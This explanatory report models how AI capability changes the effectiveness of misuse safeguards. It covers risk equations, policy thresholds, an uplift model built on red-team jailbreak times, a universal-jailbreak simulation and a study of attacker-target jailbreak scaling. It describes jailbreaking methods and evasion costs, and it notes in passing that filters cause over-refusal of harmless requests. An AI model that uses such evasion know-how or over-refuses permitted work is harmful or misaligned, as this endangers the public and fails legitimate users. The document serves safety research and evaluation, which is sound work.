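# How AI capability affects safeguards against misuse: models and the question of a threshold

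## What is being modelled and what a threshold can mean

Misuse of an AI system is its deliberate use by a person to cause harm that the developer does not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the system itself knowingly works against its developer's wishes. Developers of general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini) worry most about misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological weapons, and they use safeguards to make it harder. These safeguards are imperfect, and the models keep getting more capable. This raises the questions of whether a safeguard holds better or worse as the model behind it improves, and whether there is a level of capability beyond which safeguards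 no longer keep the danger acceptably low.

### Safeguards and the people who try to get past them

Some safeguards are built into the model itself. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, its developer trains it further on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or on human ratings that favour harmless answers. This refusal training seems rather shallow. Shah and colleagues cite a finding that most of its effect is on the opening words of the reply. A more thorough approach would be to remove the dangerous knowledge, either by removing the relevant texts before training or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress an ability the model already has. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, finds that removing texts works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours,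 and that current unlearning methods can be fragile.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters check each request and answer and block those that look dangerous. Monitoring works more slowly. It identifies users who repeatedly trigger the filters, and the developer can then warn them, restrict their access or ban them. Access limits reserve the most dangerous abilities for vetted customers. All these safeguards have drawbacks. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, that refusal training makes a model turn away some innocent requests and that monitoring can compromise privacy. Since no single measure is reliable, developers can combine them, so that an attacker has to get past trained refusals, input and output filters, and monitoring.

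The stack depends on the developer running the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Whoever runs a copy can switch off the filters and train the model to stop refusing. Clifford mentions a study that undid the safety training of several models from Llama, Meta's open-weight family, for under about $200 each.

The people who try to get past safeguards range from the curious to criminals and state-backed hacking groups. A jailbreak is an input strategy that gets a model to help with a request its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain. Much of the evidence on jailbreaks comes from red teams, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. They can report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful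 requests they got fulfilled, or an evasion cost, which is the time or money they needed. Clifford recounts that users broke GPT-4's safeguards within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. Bengio and colleagues describe a later crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A real attacker may try much harder than a tester, so Shah and colleagues propose compensating by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening them for the test.

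### Risk as a product of four factors

A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 may be ample or hopeless, depending on how many people try and on what the hundredth can do. It therefore helps to write the expected harm from misuse over some period, say a year, as a product:

*R* = *N* × *E* × *H* × *S*

*N* is the number of attempts, *E* is the chance that an attempt evades the safeguards, *H* is the chance that an attacker who has evaded them then causes harm, and *S* is the average size of that harm. *R* is the residual risk with safeguards in place. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 attempts a year, if 1 in 100 evades the safeguards and 1 in 1,000 of those leads to harm costing $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

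Each factor is conditional on the step before it, so the product doesn't require the factors to be independent. But averaging each factor separately over a mixed population can give the wrong answer. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts come from idle users, who evade the safeguards 1% of the time and never do harm, and 100 come from skilled attackers, who evade them 10% of the time and then cause harm in 1 case in 100. The expected number of harmful incidents is 0.1 a year. Multiplying the 1,000 attempts by the average evasion rate (1.9%) and the average harmfulness of everyone who tries (0.1%) gives 0.019, less than a fifth of the true figure, because the people more likely to evade the safeguards are also more likely to cause harm afterwards.

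In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual paper without calibrated estimates, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to multiplying risk factors by default, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Multiplication seems justified when the factors are successive steps, since nobody does harm through a guarded model without first trying and then getting past the guard. But *R* leaves out the harm the same person might still do with a less guarded model or a textbook. To find how much danger a model adds, one has to replace *H* with the uplift, which is the increase in the attacker's chance of causing harm over their chance without the model.

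Capability can enter every factor, and in both directions. Many of the entries below follow Shah and colleagues.

| Factor | How greater capability could raise it | How greater capability could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, *N* | More valuable help attracts more attackers; AI help in avoiding detection weakens deterrence | Better monitoring makes an attempt look futile or risky |
| Evasion, *E* | Attackers use AI to search for jailbreaks; new abilities open new ways in | The model and its filters recognise disguised requests |
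| Harm once evaded, *H* | The advice is right more often, and the model can do more of the work | Defenders use AI too, for instance to patch software quickly |
| Size of harm, *S* | One person can run many operations at once | AI-assisted defences contain the damage |

The reasons in the first column look stronger for *H* than for anything else. Clifford thought that GPT-4's tendency to make factual mistakes limited its usefulness for cyberattacks, which implies that a low *H* was preventing some of the misuse that people thought safeguards were preventing. A more accurate model removes that limit even if the safeguards stay the same.

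Because the factors multiply, their proportional changes compound. If a new generation of models raises *N*, *H* and *S* by 30% each, the three together rise about 2.2-fold, and *E* has to fall by more than half just to keep the risk level. With *q* for capability, and for smooth changes:

d ln *R*/d*q* = d ln *N*/d*q* + d ln *E*/d*q* + d ln *H*/d*q* + d ln *S*/d*q*

If the other three factors grow, risk falls with capability only where *E* shrinks faster, in proportion, than they grow together.

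### Capability has no natural unit

Sienicki and Sienicki note that there is no agreed single measure of *q*. The simplest candidate is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one scale. Another measure is task length, the time a person would need for the longest jobs that an AI completes reliably. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put this at about half an hour for some programming tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model, is easy to count, but it misses the growing share of progress that comes from techniques applied after the initial training. Any single number also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. For example, a model can be excellent at mathematics but middling at the laboratory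 knowledge that a weapons-maker would need.

The choice of measure matters when looking for a threshold, because the steepness of a curve depends on the scale of its horizontal axis. Suppose that risk is proportional to task length *L* in hours, and that the score on some benchmark is *L*/(1 + *L*). A one-hour model then scores 50%, a nine-hour model 90% and a 99-hour model 99%. Risk plotted against task length is a straight line, but plotted against the benchmark score it rises slowly for most of the range and then steeply, increasing elevenfold between 90% and 99%. A change of scale preserves the order of the models, the direction in which risk moves and any genuine jump, but it may not preserve an elbow in the curve. A claim that safeguards "suddenly" get worse therefore means little unless it specifies what the horizontal axis measures.

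### Three things called a threshold

People who speak of a threshold often mean a steep but smooth curve. For example, the chance that a car kills the pedestrian it hits climbs quickly over a fairly narrow range of speeds, though no single speed separates safe from deadly. For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki use the S-shaped logistic function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), which rises from 12% at *u* = −2 to 88% at *u* = 2 without a break. Several factors that worsen together can produce such a rise. Calling the midpoint of the curve a threshold is a convention.

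A tolerance crossing is the capability *q*\* at which a smoothly rising risk *R*(*q*) reaches the largest acceptable risk, a limit that somebody has chosen. The crossing matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but its position depends on that limit. If risk doubles with every unit of capability, a society willing to accept ten times the risk has a crossing about 3.3 units higher, since log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3.

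In a regime change, behaviour itself switches. A commuter pays a rising road toll until it exceeds the train fare, then takes the train. Similarly, a potential attacker weighs a prize *V* against *c*, the effort and danger of arrest involved. While *E* × *V* stays below *c*, the attacker does not try, and *N* is zero. Once a better model raises *V* far enough, attempts begin, even if the safeguards are as strong as before. The point at which this happens does not depend on how much risk society is willing to accept.

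Along a smooth curve, even a steep one, measurements of weaker models give some warning about stronger ones. A regime change is harder to anticipate, because the record below it may show almost no attacks and is a poor guide to what happens above it.

A failure threshold is a capability level beyond which safeguards no longer keep residual risk acceptable. It can arise when risk crosses a tolerance or through a regime change. A steep rise in risk does not create a threshold unless the risk also exceeds someone's limit.

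### Policy thresholds

AI companies use "threshold" in yet another sense in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' frameworks, lists capability thresholds first among the shared components. Shah and colleagues define these as levels at which access to a model would significantly add to someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Once a model reaches such a level, its developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to add much risk, and has to show that the safeguards work.

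The same paper explains why it is hard to tell whether a model has reached the level. A phrase like "meaningfully increases" an amateur's ability needs a lot of interpretation before anyone can test for it. Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment for a biological weapon, so testers use proxies such as multiple-choice questions. Because developers cannot test all the time, they set a warning point some distance below the level.

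Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) shows how this works in practice. Its "critical capability levels" are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, relative to a world without generative AI. The company may still release a model to outsiders after it reaches a level, but must first build safeguards, test them, estimate the residual risk and judge that risk acceptable. The estimate may draw on how effective the safeguards are, how widely the company will deploy the model, what other public models can already do, and how often people have attempted such misuse before. These considerations map fairly well onto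 the four factors, although a regime change would make the record of past attempts misleading.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and requires sufficient safeguards before deployment, while "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new routes and requires safeguards during development as well. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. That doubt was enough for the company to tighten its controls and pause work on Astra that did not meet them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework.

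A policy threshold marks the capability level at which safeguards become necessary, not the level at which they fail. It is based, roughly, on what the risk would be if *E* were 1. Suppose this unguarded risk doubles with each unit of capability and reaches the acceptable limit at the policy threshold. Safeguards that let through one attempt in a thousand then keep the residual risk within the limit for about ten more units, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10, provided that *E* stays constant. The failure threshold comes sooner if *E* rises with capability, and never comes if *E* at least halves with every unit.

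### Two intuitions about smarter models

So a good deal hangs on what capability does to *E*, and here two plausible lines of thought pull in opposite directions.

On the hopeful view, refusing well is a skill that improves as models become more capable. Shah and colleagues observe that most safeguards of this kind try to improve a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A more capable model should see through disguised requests that a weaker one might miss, and should also refuse fewer harmless requests, such as those from chemistry students. Filters and monitors can improve in the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that attack success rates have been falling, which is consistent with this view, though they add that the rates remain relatively high.

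On the pessimistic view, attackers have more reason to break a more capable model. It is worth weeks of effort to break a model that can really help plan a cyberattack, but only an afternoon to break one that gets the details wrong. Attackers also get better tools, because they can use one AI to attack another. A model with more abilities may also give them more to exploit. Shah and colleagues point to preliminary evidence that one class of jailbreak works better on larger models. Even a low success rate offers little reassurance if a single success could be catastrophic.

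The two views share less subject matter than they seem to. Much of the pessimistic case concerns *N*, *H* and *S*, and someone could accept all of that part while still expecting each single attempt to fail more often. The views conflict directly over *E*, because the same advance in AI improves the model and its filters and also helps the person trying to get past them. Which of the three benefits most is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ depending on whether the attacker has the newest model.

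## From the time needed to evade safeguards to the risk of harm

Red teams report the hours needed to evade safeguards and how often attempts succeed, but estimating the risk of harm from those figures takes a further step. A 40-hour delay may stop a curious teenager but barely inconvenience a group that has set aside a year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a method for this step in 2025 with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, and introduced it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The method is based on the idea that evading safeguards uses up attackers' limited time, so some give up and the rest make less progress.

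### Safety cases

The method is part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The AI Security Institute expects these arguments to become more complex once a developer can no longer rely on the model's limited capabilities alone.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. The 2025 safety case is an attempt at the last step for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices make a dangerous pathogen.

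Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a chosen limit. Three claims support this. First, experts have judged that only one route to harm could push the risk over the limit. Second, the safeguards, together with a promise to correct problems within a month, keep the risk from that route below the limit. Third, the developer will keep the safeguards in place. The second claim needs an estimate of risk, which passing a test does not provide. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimal standard for resisting jailbreaks, similarly says that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure and that a full safety case needs deep risk modelling.

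### Measuring the cost of evasion

The developer first collects requests that a novice would need to make to cause harm, or safer stand-ins for them. A red team is then timed as it tries to get these requests fulfilled. The imaginary developer uses both contractors, who get a wage plus a bonus for success, and members of the public, who are paid only for success through a bounty programme. Neither group should own shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to find ways around the safeguards.

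The result is a curve showing the total time an attacker needs to get a given number of requests past the safeguards. Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer can measure some separately and combine the results. For account bans, the developer estimates how much time an attacker loses regaining access and adds it to the total.

The rules mostly favour the attacker. Testers have at least the resources and information that a novice would have. They may word requests however they like and start with the easiest ones, whereas a novice needs the answers in a useful order. The developer patches newly found weaknesses once a day. With daily patches alone, a tester with a new jailbreak could get through all the requests before the next patch, much faster than a novice could use the answers. In the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled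 requests, the most that experts in the example think a novice could use in a day.

Such a curve can go out of date quickly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies reports that the time needed to evade safeguards rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. This time can also fall suddenly if someone publishes a jailbreak, so the institute recommends testing throughout deployment.

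### From evasion time to expected harm

The calculation, which the institute calls an uplift model, needs several other inputs. Experts on the threat estimate *a*, the number of attempts per year, and *D*, the average damage from a successful attempt, which were *N* and *S* in the earlier product. They also estimate *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*₀(*t*), the chance that an attempt lasting *t* days succeeds without an AI assistant.

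Tests of the model without its safeguards help the experts to estimate *p*₁(*t*), the chance of success with an unguarded assistant, and *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day. The red team supplies *C*(*r*), the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. From these the developer works out *p*₂(*t*), the chance of success with the guarded assistant:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *C*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

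An attacker who has had *r* requests fulfilled is as far along as someone who made the same *r* requests of an unguarded assistant, but has taken *C*(*r*) longer to get there. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, and evading the safeguards for 30 requests takes an extra 20 days. The novice then has the same chance of success after 30 days as they would have had after 10 days without safeguards. With safeguards, the chance of success rises more slowly over time but eventually reaches the same level, so someone with unlimited patience would do as well as they would without them.

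The developer then averages over how long attackers persist, and subtracts the risk that would exist anyway:

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

*U* is the extra expected harm per year due to the guarded assistant. The published equation for *R*₀ has *p*₁ in place of *p*₀, which must be a mistake. As printed, *R*₀ would be the risk with an unguarded assistant, so *U* could never be positive, however weak the safeguards were, and *p*₀ would be defined but never used.

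In an example with invented numbers, half of the attackers give up after 20 days and half after 100. The first group's chance of success is 1% without AI, 2% with an unguarded assistant and 1% with a guarded one. The second group's chances are 5%, 20% and 8%. The averages across both groups are 3%, 11% and 4.5%. With ten attempts a year and $1 billion in damage per success, the expected annual harm is $300 million without AI, $1.1 billion with the unguarded assistant and $450 million with the guarded one. The safeguards therefore reduce the harm added by the assistant from $800 million a year to $150 million. All of that $150 million comes from the attackers who persist for 100 days, since the others succeed 1% of the time with or without the guarded assistant.

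The calculation is unnecessary if evading the safeguards usually takes more time than the answer saves, because the attacker is then better off without the assistant. The equations can even give a negative *U* in this case, because the modelled attacker keeps trying to get past the safeguards when a textbook would be quicker. A real attacker can give up, so in practice safeguards can reduce the uplift only to about zero.

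Subtracting *R*₀ fits the advice of Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), who recommend uplift relative to conventional tools as a core safety measure, but it leaves open which tools count as conventional. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are adequate, compares the present with a fixed baseline, a world where attackers had only the sorts of tools available in 2023. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with a moving baseline for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw would have scored as severe in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it, but scores zero now that every scanner detects it. With a moving baseline, *U* can shrink while the total danger grows, because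 danger that other tools now pose is counted in *R*₀. A developer deciding whether to release one more model may reasonably use the moving baseline, but the fixed one is probably better for judging how dangerous AI has become.

### Which assumptions weaken as models improve

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Its designers say some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs so that any error overstates the risk.

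| Assumption | What a more capable model may change |
|---|---|
| A novice must spend at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm | The work may take days |
| A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time | More valuable help may attract more people |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers may share jailbreaks and AI tools, so that successes come in clusters |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It may also increase the damage from each success |
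| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | A few requests may be enough, so attackers can save the assistant for steps they cannot manage alone |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | An AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself, may make good use of many more |

If the third assumption is wrong and events cluster, the average annual harm stays the same unless one attempt alters the chances of another, because expected values add up whether or not events are independent. Clustering does make a very bad year more likely. Using high figures for the number of attempts and the requests per day makes the second and sixth assumptions conservative. But a figure that was high for last year's model may be too low for this year's model, which nobody will have observed yet.

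The first assumption worries me less for present-day biology than for other threats, but it is the one on which the whole approach leans.

Anthropic similarly assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It concedes that someone might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help, and it has provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis. According to the uplift model paper, this kind of safety case is also hard to justify where a few requests are enough for serious harm. Greater capability tends to reduce the number of requests needed, since a better model can do more useful work in each answer.

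If the fourth assumption is wrong, it is harder to compensate with a generous estimate. When the assistant changes *D* as well as the time needed, the developer can no longer put a single factor *aD* in front of both integrals and has to estimate damage separately with and without the assistant.

### When a universal jailbreak appears overnight

Safeguards that were adequate at release may stop working later. To see how much time a developer would have, the institute and its collaborators simulated a deployment in which novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely. Someone partway through an attempt keeps their progress. The simulation finds the point on the unguarded curve with the same chance of success, and the attempt continues from there at the unguarded speed.

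Averaged over many runs, the annual risk settles at a low level, then climbs quickly after the jailbreak and settles at a higher one. With the example inputs, it takes three months to pass the acceptable limit. The imaginary developer has promised to respond within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, which leaves two months to spare.

The three-month delay is based on illustrative inputs and is not a forecast. There is a delay because harm takes time to prepare. On the day of the jailbreak, most attackers are far from success, and they need time to get to where they would have been without safeguards. A more capable model shortens the delay because attackers progress faster once the safeguards are gone, and because the risk rises toward a higher final level and so passes a fixed limit sooner.

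A rough calculation, which is not part of the institute's work, shows how large these effects could be. Suppose the risk is negligible before the jailbreak and then climbs towards a final level *P* as *P*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)), where a smaller τ means a faster climb. If the limit is half of *P* and the risk reaches it after 90 days, τ is about 130 days. With a better model that doubles *P*, the risk reaches the same limit on day 37. If the model also halves τ, the risk reaches the limit on day 19, and a one-month response is too slow. If a model is so weak that *P* is below the limit, the risk never reaches it.

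The simulation assumes that a jailbroken assistant behaves just like an unguarded one, which overstates the danger if jailbreaks make a model less competent. In its 2025 argument, Anthropic treated such losses of competence as somewhat reassuring, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) finds that they are smaller in more capable Claude models. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not affect the number or timing of attempts. This probably understates the danger, because a widely publicised jailbreak might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

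How fast developers can respond depends on the kind of response needed. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its filters within 1 to 10 days, but that it might need weeks to months to respond to attacks that expose a fundamental weakness. In one test, retraining a filter on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

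Withdrawing a model is faster than repairing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Access returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to The Decoder, the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The episode fits within the one-month allowance, but it was an easy case in some respects. The jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes that it justified a recall. Without a government order, a developer might be slower to withdraw a popular product.

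The promised month also starts only when the developer notices the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the traffic of Anthropic's contractors. Contractors are presumably easier to identify than the general public, so the added danger may have been small. But the safety case includes the claim that the developer will keep the safeguards in place, and for eleven months that claim was false for part of the traffic, which red-teaming the filters themselves would not have revealed.

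### How much stronger must safeguards become?

The same framework can also be used to work out how much delay a developer needs as the model improves. The answer depends heavily on whether the attacker must spend time evading safeguards only once or for every request. The following example, including its numbers, was invented for this report.

Suppose that an attacker with an unguarded model has succeeded by day *t* with probability 1 − e^(−*kt*). The rate *k* stands for capability. At *k* = 0.001 per day, success takes 1,000 days on average, and at *k* = 0.1 it takes ten. Suppose also that the time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with mean *m* = 30 days, so that about a third of them are still trying after a month and about one in 100 after 138 days. Leave aside what they could achieve without AI. Averaging the chance of success over all attackers gives

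∫ (1 − e^(−*kt*)) (1/*m*) e^(−*t*/*m*) d*t* = *km*/(1 + *km*)

An attempt ends when the person either succeeds, at a rate of *k* per day, or gives up, at a rate of 1/*m*.

In the first version, every request costs extra time, so that all the work takes *s* times as long. Success then comes at a rate of *k*/*s*, and the risk per attempt is *km*/(*s* + *km*). In the second version, the attacker spends *c* days finding a universal jailbreak and then works at full speed. A share e^(−*c*/*m*) of attackers last that long. Because the exponential distribution has no memory, those who do are prepared to go on for another 30 days on average, and the risk is e^(−*c*/*m*) × *km*/(1 + *km*). If the developer will accept a 1% chance of success per attempt, the safeguards need the following strengths:

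| Capability *k* (per day) | Risk per attempt without safeguards | Slowdown *s* needed | One-off cost *c* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.9% | about 3 times | 32 days |
| 0.01 | 23% | about 30 times | 94 days |
| 0.1 | 75% | about 297 times | 130 days |

The slowdown needed is 99*km*, so it grows in proportion to capability and has no upper limit. A slowdown still gives every attacker some help from the first day, and a sufficiently capable model makes even a little help dangerous. The one-off delay needed rises quickly at first, then levels off, and never exceeds 138 days (*m* × ln 100). By then only one attacker in 100 is still trying, and even a perfect model cannot help those who have given up.

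The risk levels off even without the exponential curve. If evading the safeguards takes a one-off amount of time that 99% of attackers are unwilling to spend, the risk stays at or below 1%, whatever the distribution of patience. This holds only if each attacker has to spend that time. If one person finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, *c* drops to almost nothing for everyone else.

A red team that reports only its average evasion time can make safeguards look several times better than they are. Suppose half of the attackers get a jailbreak from a forum in one day and the other half need 129 days to find their own. The average is 65 days. If everyone needed 65 days, 11% of attackers would keep trying long enough to evade the safeguards. With the split, 49% do, nearly all of them those who use the forum.

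Real safeguards impose both a one-off delay and a further delay for each question. In a public challenge run by Anthropic on an earlier version of its filters, 339 testers got past them for the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so for all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Even after seven successes, the last question took at least three more hours of active work. If a project needs 50 answers at three hours each, that adds 150 hours, or about 19 eight-hour days. A 30-day project would then take about 1.6 times as long, well short of the factor of 3 that the example requires for its weakest model. Novices would probably need longer than these testers, who also did not have to worry about being caught.

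When safeguards impose both a one-off delay and a slowdown, the risk is the product e^(−*c*/*m*) × *km*/(*s* + *km*). A one-off delay of 60 days reduces the slowdown needed at *k* = 0.1 from 297 to about 38. The slowdown needed still grows in proportion to *k*, and it falls to zero only when the one-off delay reaches 138 days.

Patching forces an attacker to keep finding new jailbreaks. If a jailbreak takes *c* days to find and works for *w* days before the developer blocks it, the whole project takes roughly 1 + *c*/*w* times as long, on top of the first search. Faster patching therefore increases the slowdown, while making universal jailbreaks harder to find increases both the slowdown and the time needed for the first search.

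Anthropic's argument focuses on publicly known universal jailbreaks, which the company expected to be available on one day in every 5 to 10, or less often. Anthropic does not convert this into a risk estimate, saying that no solid real-world statistics exist. Under the example's assumptions, an attacker who could work only on those days would take 5 to 10 times as long. A tenfold slowdown meets the 1% limit only if the unguarded risk is below about 9%, and a fivefold slowdown only if it is below about 5%. Jailbreaks that damage the model's answers, and the chance of being caught, would reduce the risk further. Even so, a level of availability that is reassuring for a modestly helpful model would be far too high for a very capable one. In a 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still considers the availability and repair of such jailbreaks when it assesses this threat.

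Jailbreaks that work for only one question at a time pose a similar difficulty. Anthropic says its measures against weapons of mass destruction do not aim to defend against these, although they may stop some incidentally. That seems sensible while a project needs dozens of answers, because finding a new jailbreak for each one is slow. But in this per-request case, the slowdown that safeguards must impose keeps growing with capability, and a project may also need fewer answers from a better model.

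The 138-day ceiling assumes that attackers' average patience stays the same, but they may well be willing to spend longer on breaking a model that offers them more. Suppose average patience doubles with each step in the table, from 30 days to 60 and then 120. The one-off delay needed becomes 32, 217 and 543 days, and the slowdown factor needed becomes 3, 59 and almost 1,200. The ceiling is always about 4.6 times the average patience, so there is no fixed ceiling if patience keeps growing.

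The risk can exceed the acceptable level even if attackers' average patience stays the same. If 2 attackers in 100 belong to well-funded groups that will keep trying for years, a delay of 138 days stops almost everyone else but not those two, and with a capable enough model they already pose twice the acceptable risk.

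## How jailbreak success depends on the gap between attacker and model

The chance *E* that an attempt evades the safeguards depends on the attacker's ability as well as the model's, so a red team's result reflects both. If testers broke last year's model in an hour and need a day for this year's, the new model may be much better at refusing, or the testers may have failed to keep up with it. Separating these explanations requires varying the attacker and the target independently, which is hard with human attackers but fairly easy with AI models as attackers.

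In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured attack success across more than 600 attacker-target pairs and fitted a curve that predicts it from the difference in capability. The curve's forecasts differ greatly depending on whether the attacker's capability stays fixed or improves.

### More than 600 pairs

The attackers were 22 open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Chat models usually refuse to help attack another model, so the researchers first trained the attackers not to refuse, which hardly changed their general ability. The 29 targets were the original versions of these 22 models and seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

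In each trial, the attacker tried to talk the target into fulfilling a harmful request. The researchers used four published methods modelled on human persuasion and 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for such tests. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each request, which counted as fulfilled if a separate model judged that any attempt had worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method, since a real attacker needs only one that works.

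They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. A random guesser scores about 11%, and the attackers scored between 15% and 62%.

Average attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The correlation was strongest for social-science questions, such as those on psychology, and weaker for science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that jailbreaking by conversation draws on the same skills as persuading people, though a correlation with test scores can't establish that.

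Targets with higher scores were harder to jailbreak. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score rose toward 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that.

### The curve

To describe both effects at once, the researchers converted scores into log-odds. For a score *p* between 0 and 1, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 1.1 and 90% becomes 2.2. The capability gap between an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t* is then

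δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line to the log-odds of attack success:

logit(success) = *k*δ + *b*

The line becomes the S-shaped curve σ(*k*δ + *b*) when the log-odds are converted back into a success rate. The slope *k* is how much the log-odds of success rise for each one-unit increase in δ, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues forecast with the median line across targets, for which they report *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

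It is unclear how to read *b* = −0.79. If it is the intercept, an attacker who matches the target succeeds 31% of the time. But the paper also lists a separate fit for each target, and the median intercept of those fits, excluding the four outliers discussed below, is about +1.2, or 77% success between equals. The text also describes an attacker as highly effective as long as it matches the target. These results would be consistent if −0.79 were the gap at which success reaches 50%. The curve would then be σ(1.73(δ + 0.79)), which gives 80% success between equals. This is probably the intended meaning, and the calculations below use it unless otherwise noted. The slope is the same on either reading, so the direction of every trend is unaffected.

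With outliers excluded, target capability alone explains 83% of the variance in how easy the targets were to jailbreak (*R*² = 0.83). The fits for single targets are looser, with an average *R*² of about 0.6 for the success rates themselves. Values are near 0.8 for several Qwen2.5 models but only 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 for OpenAI's o3, so the curve is less reliable for the most advanced targets, which matter most for a forecast. However, the researchers report that the curve for the Qwen2.5 family predicts success against the closed frontier models well, although they did not use those models to fit it.

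The outliers are the four earliest Llama models in the study, Llama 2 in three sizes and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They resisted jailbreaks far better than their scores would predict. According to the models' fitted lines, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds about 2% of the time against the smallest Llama 2 and 94% of the time against the largest Qwen2.5. On the median slope, a difference that large would require a capability gap of about four units, roughly the distance between a model that scores 50% and one that scores 98%.

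So safety training can matter as much as a very large difference in capability. It may have a drawback, since Llama 2 also refuses many harmless requests. The small Llama 3 may be robust because its developers seem to have trained it on examples of attacks, which could have prepared it for these particular methods. Later Llama models follow the general trend again.

### A person of fixed ability

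Panfilov and colleagues use an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% to represent a person who attacks every new model unaided. The table shows what the median curve predicts for this attacker as the models improve.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap δ | Predicted success | Predicted success if −0.79 is the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 99% | 89% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 94% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 80% | 31% |
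| 95% | −0.77 | 51% | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 17% | 2% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 6% | 0.7% |

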